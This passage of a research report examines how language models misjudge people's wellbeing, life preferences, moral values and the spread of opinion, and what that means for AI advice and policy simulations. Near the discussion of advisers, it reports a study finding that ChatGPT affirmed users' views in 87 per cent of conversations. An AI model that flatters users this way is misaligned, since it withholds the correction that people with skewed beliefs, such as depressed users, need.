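The remaining possible explanation is that people in distress write more about their feelings, so models learn that distress is common. In the earlier example, the 8 per cent of people who were depressed wrote 47 per cent of the posts about mood. A model that learned about the public from such posts would overestimate depression, and all four of Keough's models did overestimate it. This explanation also fits the similarity between the simulated average and the internet panel's average, since both may reflect the kind of people who describe their feelings online.

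The lack of severe cases is harder to explain by an excess of distress in online text. Forums for depression contain many accounts by people who can hardly get out of bed, so a model that relied on them too heavily should produce too many scores above 20. Keough's models produced almost none. Post-training makes simulated respondents more alike, so it could have removed the extremes, but then the text would be only part of the explanation. An excess of distress in the text should also lead a model to overestimate the loneliness of an unspecified adult, but Mistral's estimate was about right and DeepSeek's was too low.

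None of these studies compared a base model with its post-trained version, so we can't tell from them which stage of training produced the errors. Keough says the necessary next steps include that comparison and a prompt that asks for a varied population instead of one patient at a time. If a base model already portrayed healthy people as mildly depressed, even when the answer scale was reversed, the training text would become a more likely explanation, and post-training habits and a preference for middle answers would become less likely ones.

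## What models infer about what people want

A model that overestimates how many people are depressed may still have learned a lot about what people want from life. People constantly write about lives they envy, pity or regret, which can reveal what they care about even if it misrepresents their usual mood. The strongest evidence that models learn this comes from an experiment in which OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and a broad sample of Americans chose between the same life stories.

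### Choosing between two lives

In *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026) began with 28 invented lives, each told in a few paragraphs. An example they published but did not use in the experiment is about a folk musician from Tennessee who tours with her brothers, collects cowboy boots, never marries and dies of meningitis. The researchers randomly varied the person's income, year of birth and age at death (from 60 to 90), and sometimes added a sentence about good health or hardship at work. Participants read two stories and answered "Which life would you prefer for yourself?"

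In spring 2025, 2,907 Americans made 29,748 such choices. The researchers weighted the answers to resemble the adult population in age, gender, race, education and income. They gave GPT-5.4 the same pairs, told it that it was an adult American, and had it choose either directly or after reasoning.

Abdel Haq and colleagues did this before publishing the survey or its results, so the model cannot have copied the answers. But it may have learned from older research on what people would give up for a longer life, and OpenAI had also post-trained it on human judgements. The experiment therefore doesn't show that stories and forum posts taught the model these preferences. The researchers don't establish which kinds of text matter or how much post-training contributes.

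Two people who saw the same pair agreed 61 per cent of the time, a correlation of 0.22. GPT-5.4 agreed with a person about 66 per cent of the time when it chose directly and 68 per cent after reasoning (correlations of 0.33 and 0.36), so its choice predicts a stranger's better than another stranger's choice does.

This is partly because people are inconsistent. When participants saw the same pair again about four weeks later, they made the same choice only 74 per cent of the time. The researchers used this figure to separate careless answers from real differences in taste. They estimate that people answer at random about 30 per cent of the time, and that their real preferences between the two lives split 80 to 20 on average. GPT-5.4 inferred the majority's preference in an estimated 86 per cent of pairs when choosing directly and 92 per cent after reasoning, assuming it chose at random in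 the remaining pairs. These estimates are uncertain, and the 95 per cent interval for the 86 per cent estimate runs from about 63 to 100 per cent.

The random variation in the stories also shows how much income people would trade for other things. Compared with people, GPT-5.4 choosing directly responded 1.27 times as strongly to income and 1.84 times as strongly to length of life. Dividing the second figure by the first gives about 1.45, so its choices put roughly 45 per cent more value on a longer life, measured in income, than people's did. The exact figures are:

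| Value measured in income | GPT-5.4, direct choice | GPT-5.4, after reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| A longer life | 44% above people's | 126% above people's |
| Avoiding hardship at work | 32% below people's | 75% above people's |

Both direct figures are within 50 per cent of the human ones, and neither difference is statistically significant. But the test is not very sensitive. The interval for longevity runs from about 2 per cent below the human value to 91 per cent above it. Reasoning made the model better at predicting choices but worse at these trade-offs. Abdel Haq and colleagues suggest that reasoning draws the model's attention to the most striking features of a story, which helps it pick the more popular life but not weigh a few extra years against a somewhat lower income.

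The order of the stories also affected the direct choices, about five times as strongly as it affected people's choices and in the opposite direction. Smaller models did worse overall. GPT-4o mini, for example, valued longevity 72 per cent less than people did.

### Why a model can find the majority and lose the minority

Predicting people better than another person can is less impressive than it sounds. Take a pair in which 80 per cent of people prefer the first life. A model that always picks the first life agrees with a randomly chosen person 80 per cent of the time. A second randomly chosen person agrees with the first only if both belong to the majority or both to the minority, which happens with probability

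0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68

The model wins by 12 points, yet its answers would suggest that everybody wants the same life.

GPT-5.4 came close to this. When the researchers repeated a pair, the model made the same direct choice about 92 per cent of the time. If each run had represented a different American, two runs would have agreed only 61 per cent of the time.

Averages are easier to learn from text than the spread of views because individual quirks largely cancel out, as they did in the tweets from American counties. To reproduce the spread, a model would also need to learn which people hold the minority view, and much of its training text reveals little about who wrote it.

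Abdel Haq and colleagues tested whether the model could use such information when given it. They told GPT-5.4 each respondent's age, gender, marital status and number of children, then added the respondent's answers to eight questions about attitudes, such as how important they considered living a long life. This changed many of the model's choices but hardly improved them. With all the information, the correlation between its choices and the respondents' own rose from 0.33 to 0.36 for direct choices and fell from 0.36 to 0.33 for reasoned ones.

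### Values outside the United States

An American sample can't show whether models know what people elsewhere want, and this one may not be a demanding test of whether they know what Americans want. The participants came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and each had already completed at least 100 surveys there. People who spend that much time online may resemble the people who write online more than other Americans do, and weighting the sample by age or income would not correct for that. Abdel Haq and colleagues suggest that models could help reveal the preferences of communities without internet access. That seems optimistic, because models have the least text about those communities.

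Aliah Zewail and colleagues tested models on many more countries in *Moral Stereotyping in Large Language Models* (2026), but studied moral values instead of life choices. They asked several versions of GPT, up to GPT-4o, how the average person in each of 48 countries would answer a questionnaire, and compared the estimates with the answers of 90,802 people. The questionnaire covers care, equality, proportionality (rewards that match merit), loyalty, authority (respect for leaders and tradition) and purity (a concern with sanctity and degradation).

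*Scientists tested AI's moral compass* (Dolan, 2026) reports that the models tended to overestimate care and authority in Western nations and to underestimate equality and purity in most nations. Across all six values, they overestimated the moral concern of people in the United States, Canada and Australia and underestimated that of people in Nigeria, Morocco and Indonesia. The errors were largest for the Middle East and Sub-Saharan Africa.

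The researchers then collected answers from another 4,666 people in nine countries where English is not the main language. They translated the survey into languages such as Arabic, Spanish and Urdu and prompted the models in the same languages. The models still underestimated the moral values of non-Western populations, so English prompts cannot fully explain the error. The pattern also held in data from 63 countries for a questionnaire based on a different theory of morality.

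Some of the error may come from the surveys. The main sample answered online, so it probably overrepresents educated people and those with good internet access. In some countries people are also more likely to agree with any survey statement, which would raise all six scores and make a model's estimates look too low. But this tendency couldn't explain why the models overestimated some values and underestimated others.

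The cause is less clear. Mohammad Atari, one of the researchers, told Dolan that models may be more accurate about countries with greater press freedom. This fits the idea that models need plenty of open writing about a country, but countries with a free press also tend to be richer. Atari thinks the errors come from both the training text and the later training that makes chatbots polite.

*Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025) found that models from both China and the United States answered a moral questionnaire and the World Values Survey more like American participants, so an American developer can't be the only reason for the American slant that *Which Humans?* found in GPT. But these were the models' own answers, and a model that answers like an American could still describe Moroccans correctly when asked about them.

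### Disagreement within a group

Even a correct national average would not show how much people in a country disagree. Ziaei (2026), in *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, compared how much real and simulated answers to six World Values Survey questions varied in 12 countries. Each prompt described one respondent in about 60 words, covering age, gender, country, religion, trust in others and general outlook. The figures below are the standard deviation of the simulated answers divided by that of the real answers, so 1 means both varied equally.

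| Version of the model | WEIRD countries | Other countries |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B, base model | 1.21 | 1.22 |
| After training on example instructions and answers | 0.81 | 0.43 |
| After further training on preferred answers | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| After additional training on survey answers | 0.76 | 0.33 |

The gap between the two groups of countries appeared only after pretraining, which counts against the simple explanation that missing text directly makes people in poorly covered countries look alike. The base model's answers varied widely, but random answers would too, so the variation doesn't show that the model understood those countries. Its answers were correct 50.3 per cent of the time, slightly worse than always giving the most common answer to each question (52.6 per cent). Post-training may have removed noise and, for countries the model knew little about, replaced it with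 a stereotype. Ziaei found almost no gap in Qwen models, so post-training does not always have this effect.

The version trained on survey answers was the most accurate, at 57.9 per cent, but for Nigeria it kept only 11 per cent of the real spread. Ziaei calculates that even an ideal method that made one best guess per person from the same descriptions would keep only about 31 per cent of the spread on average. The model kept less than that for Nigeria, Ethiopia and Kenya, so it failed to capture differences in those countries that the descriptions could have helped it predict.

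One question asked whether it is justifiable for a man to beat his wife, from 1 (never) to 10 (always). This version answered 1 for all 1,544 respondents, and so did GPT-4o. The average answer in Kenya was 3.44. When Ziaei instead asked GPT-4o for the whole distribution of answers, it reproduced some of the variation. So GPT-4o had learned that people disagree about this, even though it never gave a less acceptable answer when playing an individual respondent.

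Models also understate how much people's political preferences vary. Fuentes-Jofre and Candia (2026), in *Language models compress human preference geometry while political structure remains prompt-sensitive*, used choices between pairs of policy proposals by 3,268 adults in Chile, France and Brazil. They had models from three families make the same choices on each person's behalf, then placed real and simulated people on a map where those with similar choices sit close together. In the main comparisons, the variance of the simulated people's positions was between 0.4 and 10.5 per cent of the variance for real people.

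The models also had trouble predicting what most people preferred. On one set of Chilean choices, they matched the person's choice 53 to 61 per cent of the time, while simply ranking the proposals by popularity matched it 68 per cent of the time. These models were smaller than GPT-5.4, and Chilean policy preferences may be harder to learn from text than the appeal of a long and prosperous life.

The prompts also gave each person's political position as an unlabelled number. Fuentes-Jofre and Candia labelled the ends of the scale "extreme left" and "extreme right" for one model, Qwen3-32B. In Chile, this changed 28 per cent of its choices. The correlation between the real and simulated left–right divides went from −0.44 to 0.41, which suggests that the model had often read the scale backwards. But the simulated Chileans became even more alike, and the labels did not restore the disagreements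 within each side.

Flattening within groups can look like the opposite problem, exaggerated differences between them. A common measure is the share of the variation in answers that group membership explains:

share = variance between groups / (variance between groups + variance within groups)

Suppose two equally large political camps average 4 and 6 on some question, so the variance between them is 1. If the variance within each camp is 9, politics explains 1 / (1 + 9), or 10 per cent, of the variation. Suppose a model gets both averages right but shrinks the variance within each camp to 0.5. Politics then explains 1 / (1 + 0.5), or 67 per cent, although the gap between the camps hasn't changed.

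Those figures are close to real ones. *When Synthetic Users Fail* found that political views explain about 10 per cent of the variation in Americans' attitudes to gender roles, but 60 to 69 per cent of the variation in simulated answers. The models reduced the variation within groups and also made the gaps between groups two to four times too large. In *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, party explained 2.5 to 7.6 times as much of the variation among simulated people as among real ones, and opinions on unrelated issues were 1.6 to 4.6 times as closely correlated. So a simulated conservative is likely to hold every opinion that people associate with conservatives, which real conservatives often don't.

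### Wanting something and being satisfied with it

A person may say that time with family matters most, take a better-paid job that leaves little of it, and a year later rate their life at 8 out of 10. All three facts are evidence about what is good for that person, and none can be reliably inferred from the other two.

The life-story experiment measured hypothetical choices, and the moral questionnaires measured what people say matters. Neither measured how satisfied people were with their lives. GPT-5.4 prefers much the same lives as most Americans, but this does not show that it can predict whether people with those lives are satisfied with them.

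Pataranutaporn and colleagues found that models overestimate how much more satisfied educated people are than others, possibly because people write about education as a mark of success. If that is the reason, a model trained on such text could predict people's choices well but their satisfaction poorly.

Of the three, what people say they want and admire is probably the one that online writing records best. Families writing an obituary mention what they think mattered in a life, and people in forum threads about career regret compare the job they took with the one they turned down. Abdel Haq and colleagues argue that such writing can sometimes reveal preferences better than behaviour does, because temptation and inattention also affect what people do. For example, someone who believes that life is priceless may still forget to fasten a seatbelt.

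Text is a patchy record of the choices people make. People explain their big decisions, often in a flattering way, and rarely mention what they do out of habit. Text is probably worst at recording satisfaction, because few people who wrote about wanting a bigger house come back five years later to report whether getting one made any difference. In a study by Jaidka and colleagues, people's Facebook posts were a poor guide to their life satisfaction.

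This ranking is a judgement based on separate studies, which used different models and different groups of people. No study described here had one model predict the choices, values and satisfaction of the same people. Even the best-recorded of the three covers only wants that people are willing to admit to. Someone who would trade a close family for a large income is unlikely to say so online or have it mentioned in their obituary.

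## What the errors could do to advice and policy

A model's error about wellbeing affects people's lives only if somebody acts on it. An individual may follow a chatbot's advice about a job or an illness, and an official may use simulated respondents to choose between programmes. An error that harms people in one of these uses can be harmless in the other.

### How many people ask AI for advice

Gallup and the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital surveyed more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. They found that 82 per cent had used AI to look up information, 68 per cent had asked it for advice and 33 per cent had used it as a companion (Gault, 2026, *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*).

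Advice can include help with choosing a phone, so narrower survey questions are more useful here. AAPP's *Around 1 In 5 Young People Use AI Chatbots For Mental Health* describes two surveys by the research institute RAND. The share of American adolescents and young adults who asked chatbots for advice when sad, angry, nervous or stressed rose from around 13 per cent in early 2025 to 19 per cent in November.

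The Imagining the Digital Future Center (2026) at Elon University found that 27 per cent of American adults who use the internet have social interactions with language models. The center surveyed 1,000 of these users in May 2026. *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on 'The Rise of AI Companions'* adds that 53 per cent of them seek advice about relationships with other people and 50 per cent discuss personal problems. Together, the 27 and 53 per cent figures suggest that about one in seven American adults who use the internet asks AI for relationship advice.

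### How common a feeling is

Someone who has felt low for a month may ask a chatbot whether that is normal. If the chatbot overestimates how many people are depressed, they may decide that it is and not see a doctor. If it underestimates how many young people are lonely, a lonely student may feel like an exception. Models have made both errors, but the inflated depression scores came from models role-playing survey respondents. Models are usually more accurate when they state a figure directly, as a chatbot would here, and many chatbots can look the figure up.

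A wrong rate can also distort a model's judgement of one person. In Keough's study, the rate of probable depression came out at 18.2 per cent instead of 7.5. Suppose that an adviser starts from one of these rates and then hears from the user. By Bayes' rule, the new odds of depression are the starting odds multiplied by how much more likely a depressed person is than anyone else to say what the user said. In this illustration, a vague remark about bad sleep is three times as likely from a depressed person, and a detailed account of despair is 100 times as likely:

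| What the adviser has heard | Chance of depression, starting from 7.5% | Chance of depression, starting from 18.2% |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 7.5% | 18.2% |
| A vague remark about bad sleep | 20% | 40% |
| A detailed account of despair | 89% | 96% |

The gap between the two columns grows from 11 points to 20 after the vague remark, then shrinks to 7 after the detailed account. The wrong starting rate therefore matters most for users who mention only one ambiguous symptom. Language models don't carry out this calculation explicitly, but any adviser who has heard little about a person has to rely on assumptions about people in general.

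### What would make a person happier

The models that Pataranutaporn and colleagues tested gave too little weight to income and too much to education in their predictions. If a nurse asked such a model to choose between a better-paid job and a master's degree, it might favour the degree too strongly. This is a guess, since the study did not ask the models for advice.

University of Bath's *Why mental health advice often adds to your to-do list* (2025) reports that people, social media posts and chatbots are all much more likely to suggest doing something extra, such as yoga or journaling, than giving something up. The researchers worry that this leaves people feeling more overwhelmed. Chatbots may have learned this tendency from online text. But people also show it when they talk to each other, so those who rate chatbots' answers in post-training probably share it.

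AI advice about money leans towards caution. Stanford Graduate School of Business describes a study in which 83 per cent of AI responses mentioned liquidity (how easily users could access their money), although only 6 per cent of users had raised it. When the researchers simulated people who followed the advice, most of those over 30 built up meaningful savings, and many retired with more than $1 million. By contrast, around 40 per cent of the people who wrote the prompts had less than $10,000 in savings. De Silva, one of the researchers, links the bias towards saving to the text that models are trained on. If that is right, skewed text has made the advice more prudent than most people's behaviour, which may well benefit users.

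Chatbots also compare well with the online writing they learned from. *When AI Gives Advice* (2025) reports two studies, with 210 participants in all, in which experts compared advice from language models with the most popular replies on Reddit. The experts ranked the models' advice higher overall and on effectiveness and warmth, but they judged it as written and did not see what happened to anyone who took it.

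### Whether people follow the advice and feel better

The best evidence on whether people follow AI advice comes from a randomised trial by the UK AI Security Institute. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) had 2,302 British adults talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed their health, career or relationships, while a control group discussed hobbies.

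Two to three weeks later, 75.6 per cent of those who had discussed a personal problem said they had followed the advice, compared with 59.5 per cent of the control group. Even among people with very severe problems, 62 per cent said they had followed it. These are self-reports, and some participants may have said what they thought the researchers wanted to hear. Still, an adviser with this much influence could spread an error widely.

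The advice had no lasting effect on wellbeing that the trial could detect. People who had discussed a problem felt slightly worse immediately afterwards than those who had discussed hobbies, but the difference had disappeared by the follow-up. Between 6 and 8 per cent of participants developed notably worse symptoms of depression or anxiety, at similar rates in every group.

This is reassuring about a single conversation, but it offers little evidence about errors in the model's picture of wellbeing, because every participant talked to the same model, with whatever errors it had. To isolate the effect of an error, researchers would have to compare advice from two versions of a model, one with the error and one without.

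The trial's safety check would not have caught such errors either. A program trained on the judgements of clinicians, career coaches and counsellors screened every message, and only 0.09 per cent turned out to be potentially harmful. Advice to take a degree instead of a better-paid job would pass that check even if it rested on a mistaken idea of what satisfies people. None of the studies described here shows an error from skewed text leading to advice that made someone's life worse.

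### How a life with disability is judged

Many people with serious disabilities disagree with onlookers, who tend to assume that their lives are unhappy. Albrecht and Devlieger (1999) interviewed 153 people with disabilities for *The disability paradox*. Of those with moderate to serious disabilities, 54.3 per cent described their quality of life as good or excellent. Albrecht and Devlieger concluded that quality of life depends on a balance between body, mind and spirit, and on harmonious relationships with other people.

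Even people who work with patients can misjudge how those patients feel. The Independent Living Institute cites a 1990 study of people in rehabilitation after spinal cord injuries. The patients rated their own depression at about the level of the general population, but hospital staff consistently overestimated it.

*Residual Cognitive Capacities in Patients With Cognitive Motor Dissociation* weighs two explanations for the paradox. One is that the ratings mislead, because people judge their health against others their own age and answer differently when they know the survey is for patients. According to the paper, this cannot be the main reason. The other is that healthy people imagine disability inaccurately. They focus on what would change in their lives, forget what would stay the same, and underestimate how much people adapt.

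Some researchers doubt the paradox or its explanation. *An investigation of the longitudinal trajectory patterns of health-related quality of life* reports that Koch questioned whether there is any paradox, since money, social support and ways of coping could account for the high ratings. *A Matter of Taste?*, a study of people who live with the paralysing disease ALS and a feeding tube, disputes the idea of a balance. It found that people asked about their quality of life name the good things they still experience and do not weigh them against the bad. A high rating would then show that someone still enjoys things, though they may have lost a great deal.

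The figure of 54.3 per cent also means that almost half of the interviewees with moderate to serious disabilities did not rate their lives as good. Larger surveys find a clear gap. These are the British averages for people aged 16 to 64 in the year to June 2021, from the national statistics office, ONS:

| Question, answered from 0 to 10 | Disabled people | Other people |
|---|---|---|
| Life satisfaction | 6.5 | 7.6 |
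| Happiness yesterday | 6.4 | 7.6 |
| Anxiety yesterday | 4.6 | 3.0 |

Part of the 1.1-point gap in life satisfaction comes from the definition, because ONS counts long-term mental illness as a disability if it limits daily life. Disabled people were also much less likely to have a job (53.5 per cent against 81.6 per cent in mid-2021), so not all of the gap is due to their conditions. The gap is still too large to dismiss, although disabled people's average of 6.5 is far from misery.

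A model could therefore be wrong in either direction. If it repeats the onlookers' view, it may tell a newly paralysed person that their life will be bleak, perhaps while they are deciding about treatment. If it repeats the paradox without mentioning the surveys, it may encourage an official to think that disabled people adapt so well that they need little help. In the life satisfaction study, the models made the onlookers' error by exaggerating how much poor health lowers satisfaction. That study is the nearest test in this report, although poor health and disability are not the same thing.

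### Advisers who hear the person's own account

A disabled person who asks for advice can say how their life is going, so the adviser needs averages less. Averages matter more when someone else asks, such as a relative choosing a parent's care. *Quality of life in adults with Down syndrome*, a review of 39 studies, found that these adults rated their lives higher than the people who answered for them did. The review suggests that carers may compare the person's life with their own, or that the adults may have seen too little of other lives to compare.

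*People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a conversation can change a model's advice. Participants decided how to divide a possible prize of £97 between themselves and a malaria charity. When the researchers gave ChatGPT-5.5 the same choice without a participant, it gave the whole £97 to charity in all 20 attempts. In live conversations it suggested an amount about 64 per cent of the time, and the amounts it suggested averaged £36.70, close to the human advisers' average of £35.90.

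The experiment was about generosity, not wellbeing, but it suggests that an error measured with isolated questions may not reappear in advice. Average donations also did not differ to a statistically significant degree between participants who talked to the model (£25.80), those who talked to a person (£28.30) and those who received no advice (£30.40).

However, the model reached its lower figure by moving towards the user's view. It affirmed what the participant was doing in 87 per cent of conversations, compared with 47 per cent for human advisers. That can be a problem when the user's account is skewed. Someone who is depressed may be certain that they will never recover, and an adviser who simply agrees discards the one thing an accurate average could add, which is a check on that belief. Cheng, a researcher who studies flattering AI advice, is concerned that it will make people worse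 at handling uncomfortable situations (Stanford University, 2026).

### Simulated respondents and the effects of policies

Governments and charities need to know what a programme would change, so a model must do more than describe how people feel now. The usual measure of that change is the treatment effect, the average difference in outcomes between people who receive the programme and similar people who don't.

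Small errors in a model's estimates for two groups can produce a large error in the estimated effect of a policy or campaign. Suppose average support for a policy is 60 out of 100 without an information campaign and 64 with it. A model that estimates 57 and 67 is off by only three points each time, but it puts the campaign's effect at 10 points instead of 4.

Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, tested this with a real experiment on 59,508 people in 62 countries. It had compared 11 ways of changing people's climate beliefs, their support for climate policies and their willingness to do a task that paid for planting trees. Li and Ji gave three small language models each participant's profile and the text that the participant had seen, and asked for the answers. They compared the results with two regressions, which had learned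 from real participants. All errors are in points on a scale from 0 to 100:

| | Language models | Regressions |
|---|---|---|
| Average error in a person's answers | 24.3–26.1 | 23.0–23.7 |
| Average error in an intervention's effect | 8.7–9.4 | 4.3–4.4 |

The language models predicted answers almost as well as the regressions did, but their errors in estimating effects were about twice as large. When Li and Ji added the real answers of six similar people to each prompt, the models predicted individual answers better, but their estimates of effects got worse in eight of nine combinations of model and outcome. An official with no real experiment to check the estimates against would probably have chosen that prompt.

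The errors were largest for the tree-planting task. Among real people, belief in climate change correlated at only 0.11 with how much of the task they did. In one model's simulated answers the correlation was 0.39, so the model overstated how closely people's actions follow their opinions.

Estimates were also more accurate for interventions that appealed to group norms than for those that relied on the participant's imagination, such as writing a letter as one's future self. Li and Ji suggest that text describes norms fairly openly but leaves out much of what people draw from their own experience. If so, models may be especially poor at predicting the effects of therapy or of visits to lonely people, which also work through inner experience. This is a conjecture, because the experiment covered only climate change and the models (GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3 Haiku) were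 already old by 2026.

In other fields, models have predicted the order of effects better than their size. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) reviews two large comparisons of simulated and real effects, covering 156 and 70 experiments. The correlation was roughly 0.85 in one and 0.5 in the other, but the simulated effects were too large. In the set of 156, some models also produced significant results for up to 83 per cent of the effects that had not been significant among people. An official who relied on such a model could easily fund a programme that has no effect.

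Li and Ji list testing policy messages as an emerging use of simulated respondents. Hullman and colleagues cite a proposal to use simulated respondents for groups that are hard to reach with surveys. Aid agencies often work with such groups, and models are likely to have the least text about them.

### An example in wellbeing-years

An official can compare programmes with different aims by counting wellbeing-years. One wellbeing-year is one extra point of life satisfaction for one person for one year. In an invented example, an official can give 1,000 people either cash or schooling at the same cost, and the effects last one year.

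| Programme | True gain per person | True total | Model's estimate per person | Model's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cash | 0.30 | 300 | 0.15 | 150 |
| Schooling | 0.10 | 100 | 0.25 | 250 |

The model underweights income and overweights education, so it ranks schooling first. An official who funds schooling on that basis expects 250 wellbeing-years but gets 100. Cash would have produced 300.

Many errors would leave the ranking intact. If the model halved both effects, cash would still win by 150 to 50. If it overestimated both by 0.10, cash would win by 400 to 200. An error in the starting level of satisfaction, such as placing everyone a point too low, cancels out of the gains altogether. In general, cash stays ahead as long as

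error for schooling − error for cash < 0.20

where 0.20 is the true difference between the two gains, and an overestimate counts as a positive error. In the example, the errors are +0.15 and −0.15, which differ by 0.30, so the ranking flips. If both errors were half as large they would differ by 0.15, and the model would still choose cash.

A model that ranks programmes correctly by their effects can still lead to the wrong decision. If the official funds only programmes that produce at least 200 wellbeing-years, the model that halves both effects would lead the official to reject cash as well as schooling. An error can also change which programme looks like better value for money. If cash costs 2.5 times as much as schooling, it truly produces 120 wellbeing-years for the price of a schooling programme that produces 100. Adding 0.10 to both gains changes those figures to 160 and 200, which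 puts schooling ahead. Multiplying both gains by the same number could not cause that reversal.

The life satisfaction study does not show that real models would make the mistake in the table. The study's result for education compares people with similar incomes, so an official who took it as the full value of schooling would leave out the income that schooling can add. The survey also compared different people at one time, so it can't show how much a gift of cash would raise anyone's satisfaction.

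How long the gains last can matter as much as their size. If schooling added 0.10 a year for five years and cash added 0.30 for only one, schooling would produce 500 wellbeing-years and cash 300. A model that estimated both first-year gains correctly could still recommend the wrong programme if it got wrong how quickly people get used to having more money.

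## How the errors can be measured and reduced

Developers can change the text a model learns from, or train it further on survey results. Users can put facts in the prompt, or ask the person concerned instead of relying on the model's assumptions. A small survey of real people can correct the model's estimate of a population's average. Researchers have tested some of these remedies much more thoroughly than others.

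### Changing the training text

If a model misjudges people because its training data contains too little about them, the obvious remedy is to add more. Developers could collect more writing in languages that are poorly represented online, or pay people to describe ordinary days. The diaries that wellbeing researchers already collect would suit this purpose because they include the commuting and cooking that people rarely post about. The closest evidence comes from Jian and colleagues, who found that further training in a language made models' simulated values more accurate for its speakers, though unevenly. Nobody appears to have tested whether training on accounts of ordinary days helps.

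Whose text developers add matters more than how much they add. Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025) point out in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data* that earlier attempts to train models on posts from particular online communities had plenty of text but inherited the web's uneven coverage. Giving more weight to underrepresented authors may not be enough, since reweighting tweets by age, gender, income and education barely changed how well the tweets matched county surveys.

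Developers can also change the mix of topics. A quality filter that ranks all pages together can discard most writing about family and friends, as FineWeb-Edu does. Wettig and colleagues first fixed the share of each topic and format, then used the filter to select the highest-ranked pages within each. With FineWeb-Edu, this raised the average score on nine standard tests by two points, to 56.2 per cent, and reversed most of the drop the filter had caused on Social IQa, the test of everyday social situations.

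They chose those shares to suit two general tests, one of exam knowledge and one of common sense. A developer who cared about wellbeing could use the same method to protect writing about social life, but there is no evidence yet that this would improve a model's estimates of how satisfied people are. Better pretraining text would also not remove any errors that post-training adds.

### Supplying facts in the prompt

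Facts in a prompt cost far less than new training. Bang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?*, measured their value by comparing models with polls of different sizes. A poll of a few random people misses the true percentages by a lot, and a larger poll misses by less. If a model's average squared error equals that of a poll of r people, the model is worth r respondents:

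r = V / G

G is the model's average squared error, added up over the answer options. V is the variance of one person's answer, which is 1 minus the sum of the squared shares of people choosing each option. If people split 60 to 40 on a question, V is 1 − (0.36 + 0.16) = 0.48. A model that predicts a 50 to 50 split has a squared error of 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02, so it is about as accurate as a poll of 0.48 / 0.02 = 24 people.

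Bang and colleagues tested 16 models on 961 questions from older surveys and found that each model was as informative as between 6 and 23 human respondents. On 250 questions from polls published after the models were trained, the range was 7 to 49.

Adding real results from the same survey to the prompt made the model's estimates considerably more accurate. On 246 questions from a weekly American poll, Claude Fable 5.2's estimates were as accurate as a survey of 31 respondents when the prompt included no poll results. The equivalent number of respondents rose to about 39 when the prompt included the results of three other questions from the poll, and to about 51 with the results of half the poll. Recent results from other pollsters barely helped. On the 206 questions where Bang and colleagues compared the two sources, other pollsters' results raised the number from 30 to 31, while results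 from the same poll raised it to 54.

The largest gains came from giving a model the survey result for the whole population and asking it about groups within that population. Claude Fable 5.2's estimates for 20 groups, such as women or Republicans, went from being as accurate as surveying 27 members of the group to being as accurate as surveying 163. Simple arithmetic accounts for most of this gain. Shifting the model's original group estimates by its error for the whole population was enough to raise the figure from 27 to 116. For example, if a model estimates that 50 per cent of all adults and 40 per cent of unemployed adults are satisfied with their lives, but a survey finds 60 per cent for all adults, the estimate for unemployed adults rises by the same 10 points, to 50 per cent.

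This correction works when a model's error about a group is similar to its error about everybody. It can't fix an incorrect gap between groups, such as when Mistral's simulated older people were lonelier than its young ones. The polls were mostly about politics, so the gains for wellbeing could be smaller. Giving a model a fact can also have side effects. For example, one sentence about Sub-Saharan Africa also changed Claude's estimates for other regions.

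Users can also ask a model to estimate the distribution of answers directly instead of role-playing one answer at a time. This brought two of three models closer to the real age gap in loneliness, and it takes fewer requests. *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses* (2026) used 20 requests to build a distribution from role-played answers for each combination of question and group, while a direct estimate takes one. Bang and colleagues found that a panel of 16 simulated people did not consistently beat a direct estimate.

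Asking about several groups in one prompt might help a model keep the differences between them in proportion, but none of these studies isolates that effect. Side-by-side questions can also replace one error with another, as happened when Marks and Vollberg had two models rate all the gains and losses in one prompt.

### Training on survey answers

Fine-tuning is further training on a specific task. To fine-tune a model on survey results, researchers give it a question and a description of a group, then adjust it until its probabilities for the answers are close to the real percentages. The usual penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which adds up

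(real share) × log(real share / model's share)

over all the answers. The penalty is zero when the model matches the survey exactly. If people split 60 to 40 and the model says 30 to 70, it is about 0.19.

Suh and colleagues trained models on the answers that groups such as Southerners gave to 3,229 questions from the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation. On Pew questions about topics left out of the training, errors were 32 to 46 per cent smaller than with the best prompts. The training also reduced errors on the General Social Survey, which a different institution runs. The largest model's error there fell from 0.160 to 0.096, measured by how far its answers would have to move along the scale to match the real ones. Giving every answer an equal share produces an error of 0.208. A fresh sample of real respondents produces an error of 0.033, so the trained model's error was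 still almost three times as large.

Cao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations*, tested whether such training carries over to new countries. They trained models on World Values Survey results from 46 countries and tested them on others, including eight in Africa. As a control, they replaced the country in the test prompt with another one chosen at random. The figures below are for Llama 3 8B Instruct, and a score of 1 would mean that the predicted and real distributions were identical:

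| Test in the eight African countries | Before training | After training, random country named | After training, correct country named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions used in training | 0.650 | 0.826 | 0.881 |
| New questions | 0.589 | 0.751 | 0.783 |

The training helped in countries it had not covered, though it helped less on new questions. But about three quarters of the gain on the questions used in training remained when the prompt named the wrong country. The model had mostly learned how people in general answer these questions, and much less about how Ethiopians or Kenyans differ from others. Cao and colleagues also found that predictions still varied too little between countries. This kind of fine-tuning would therefore only partly correct a model that underestimates how satisfied Mexicans are compared with people in similar circumstances elsewhere.

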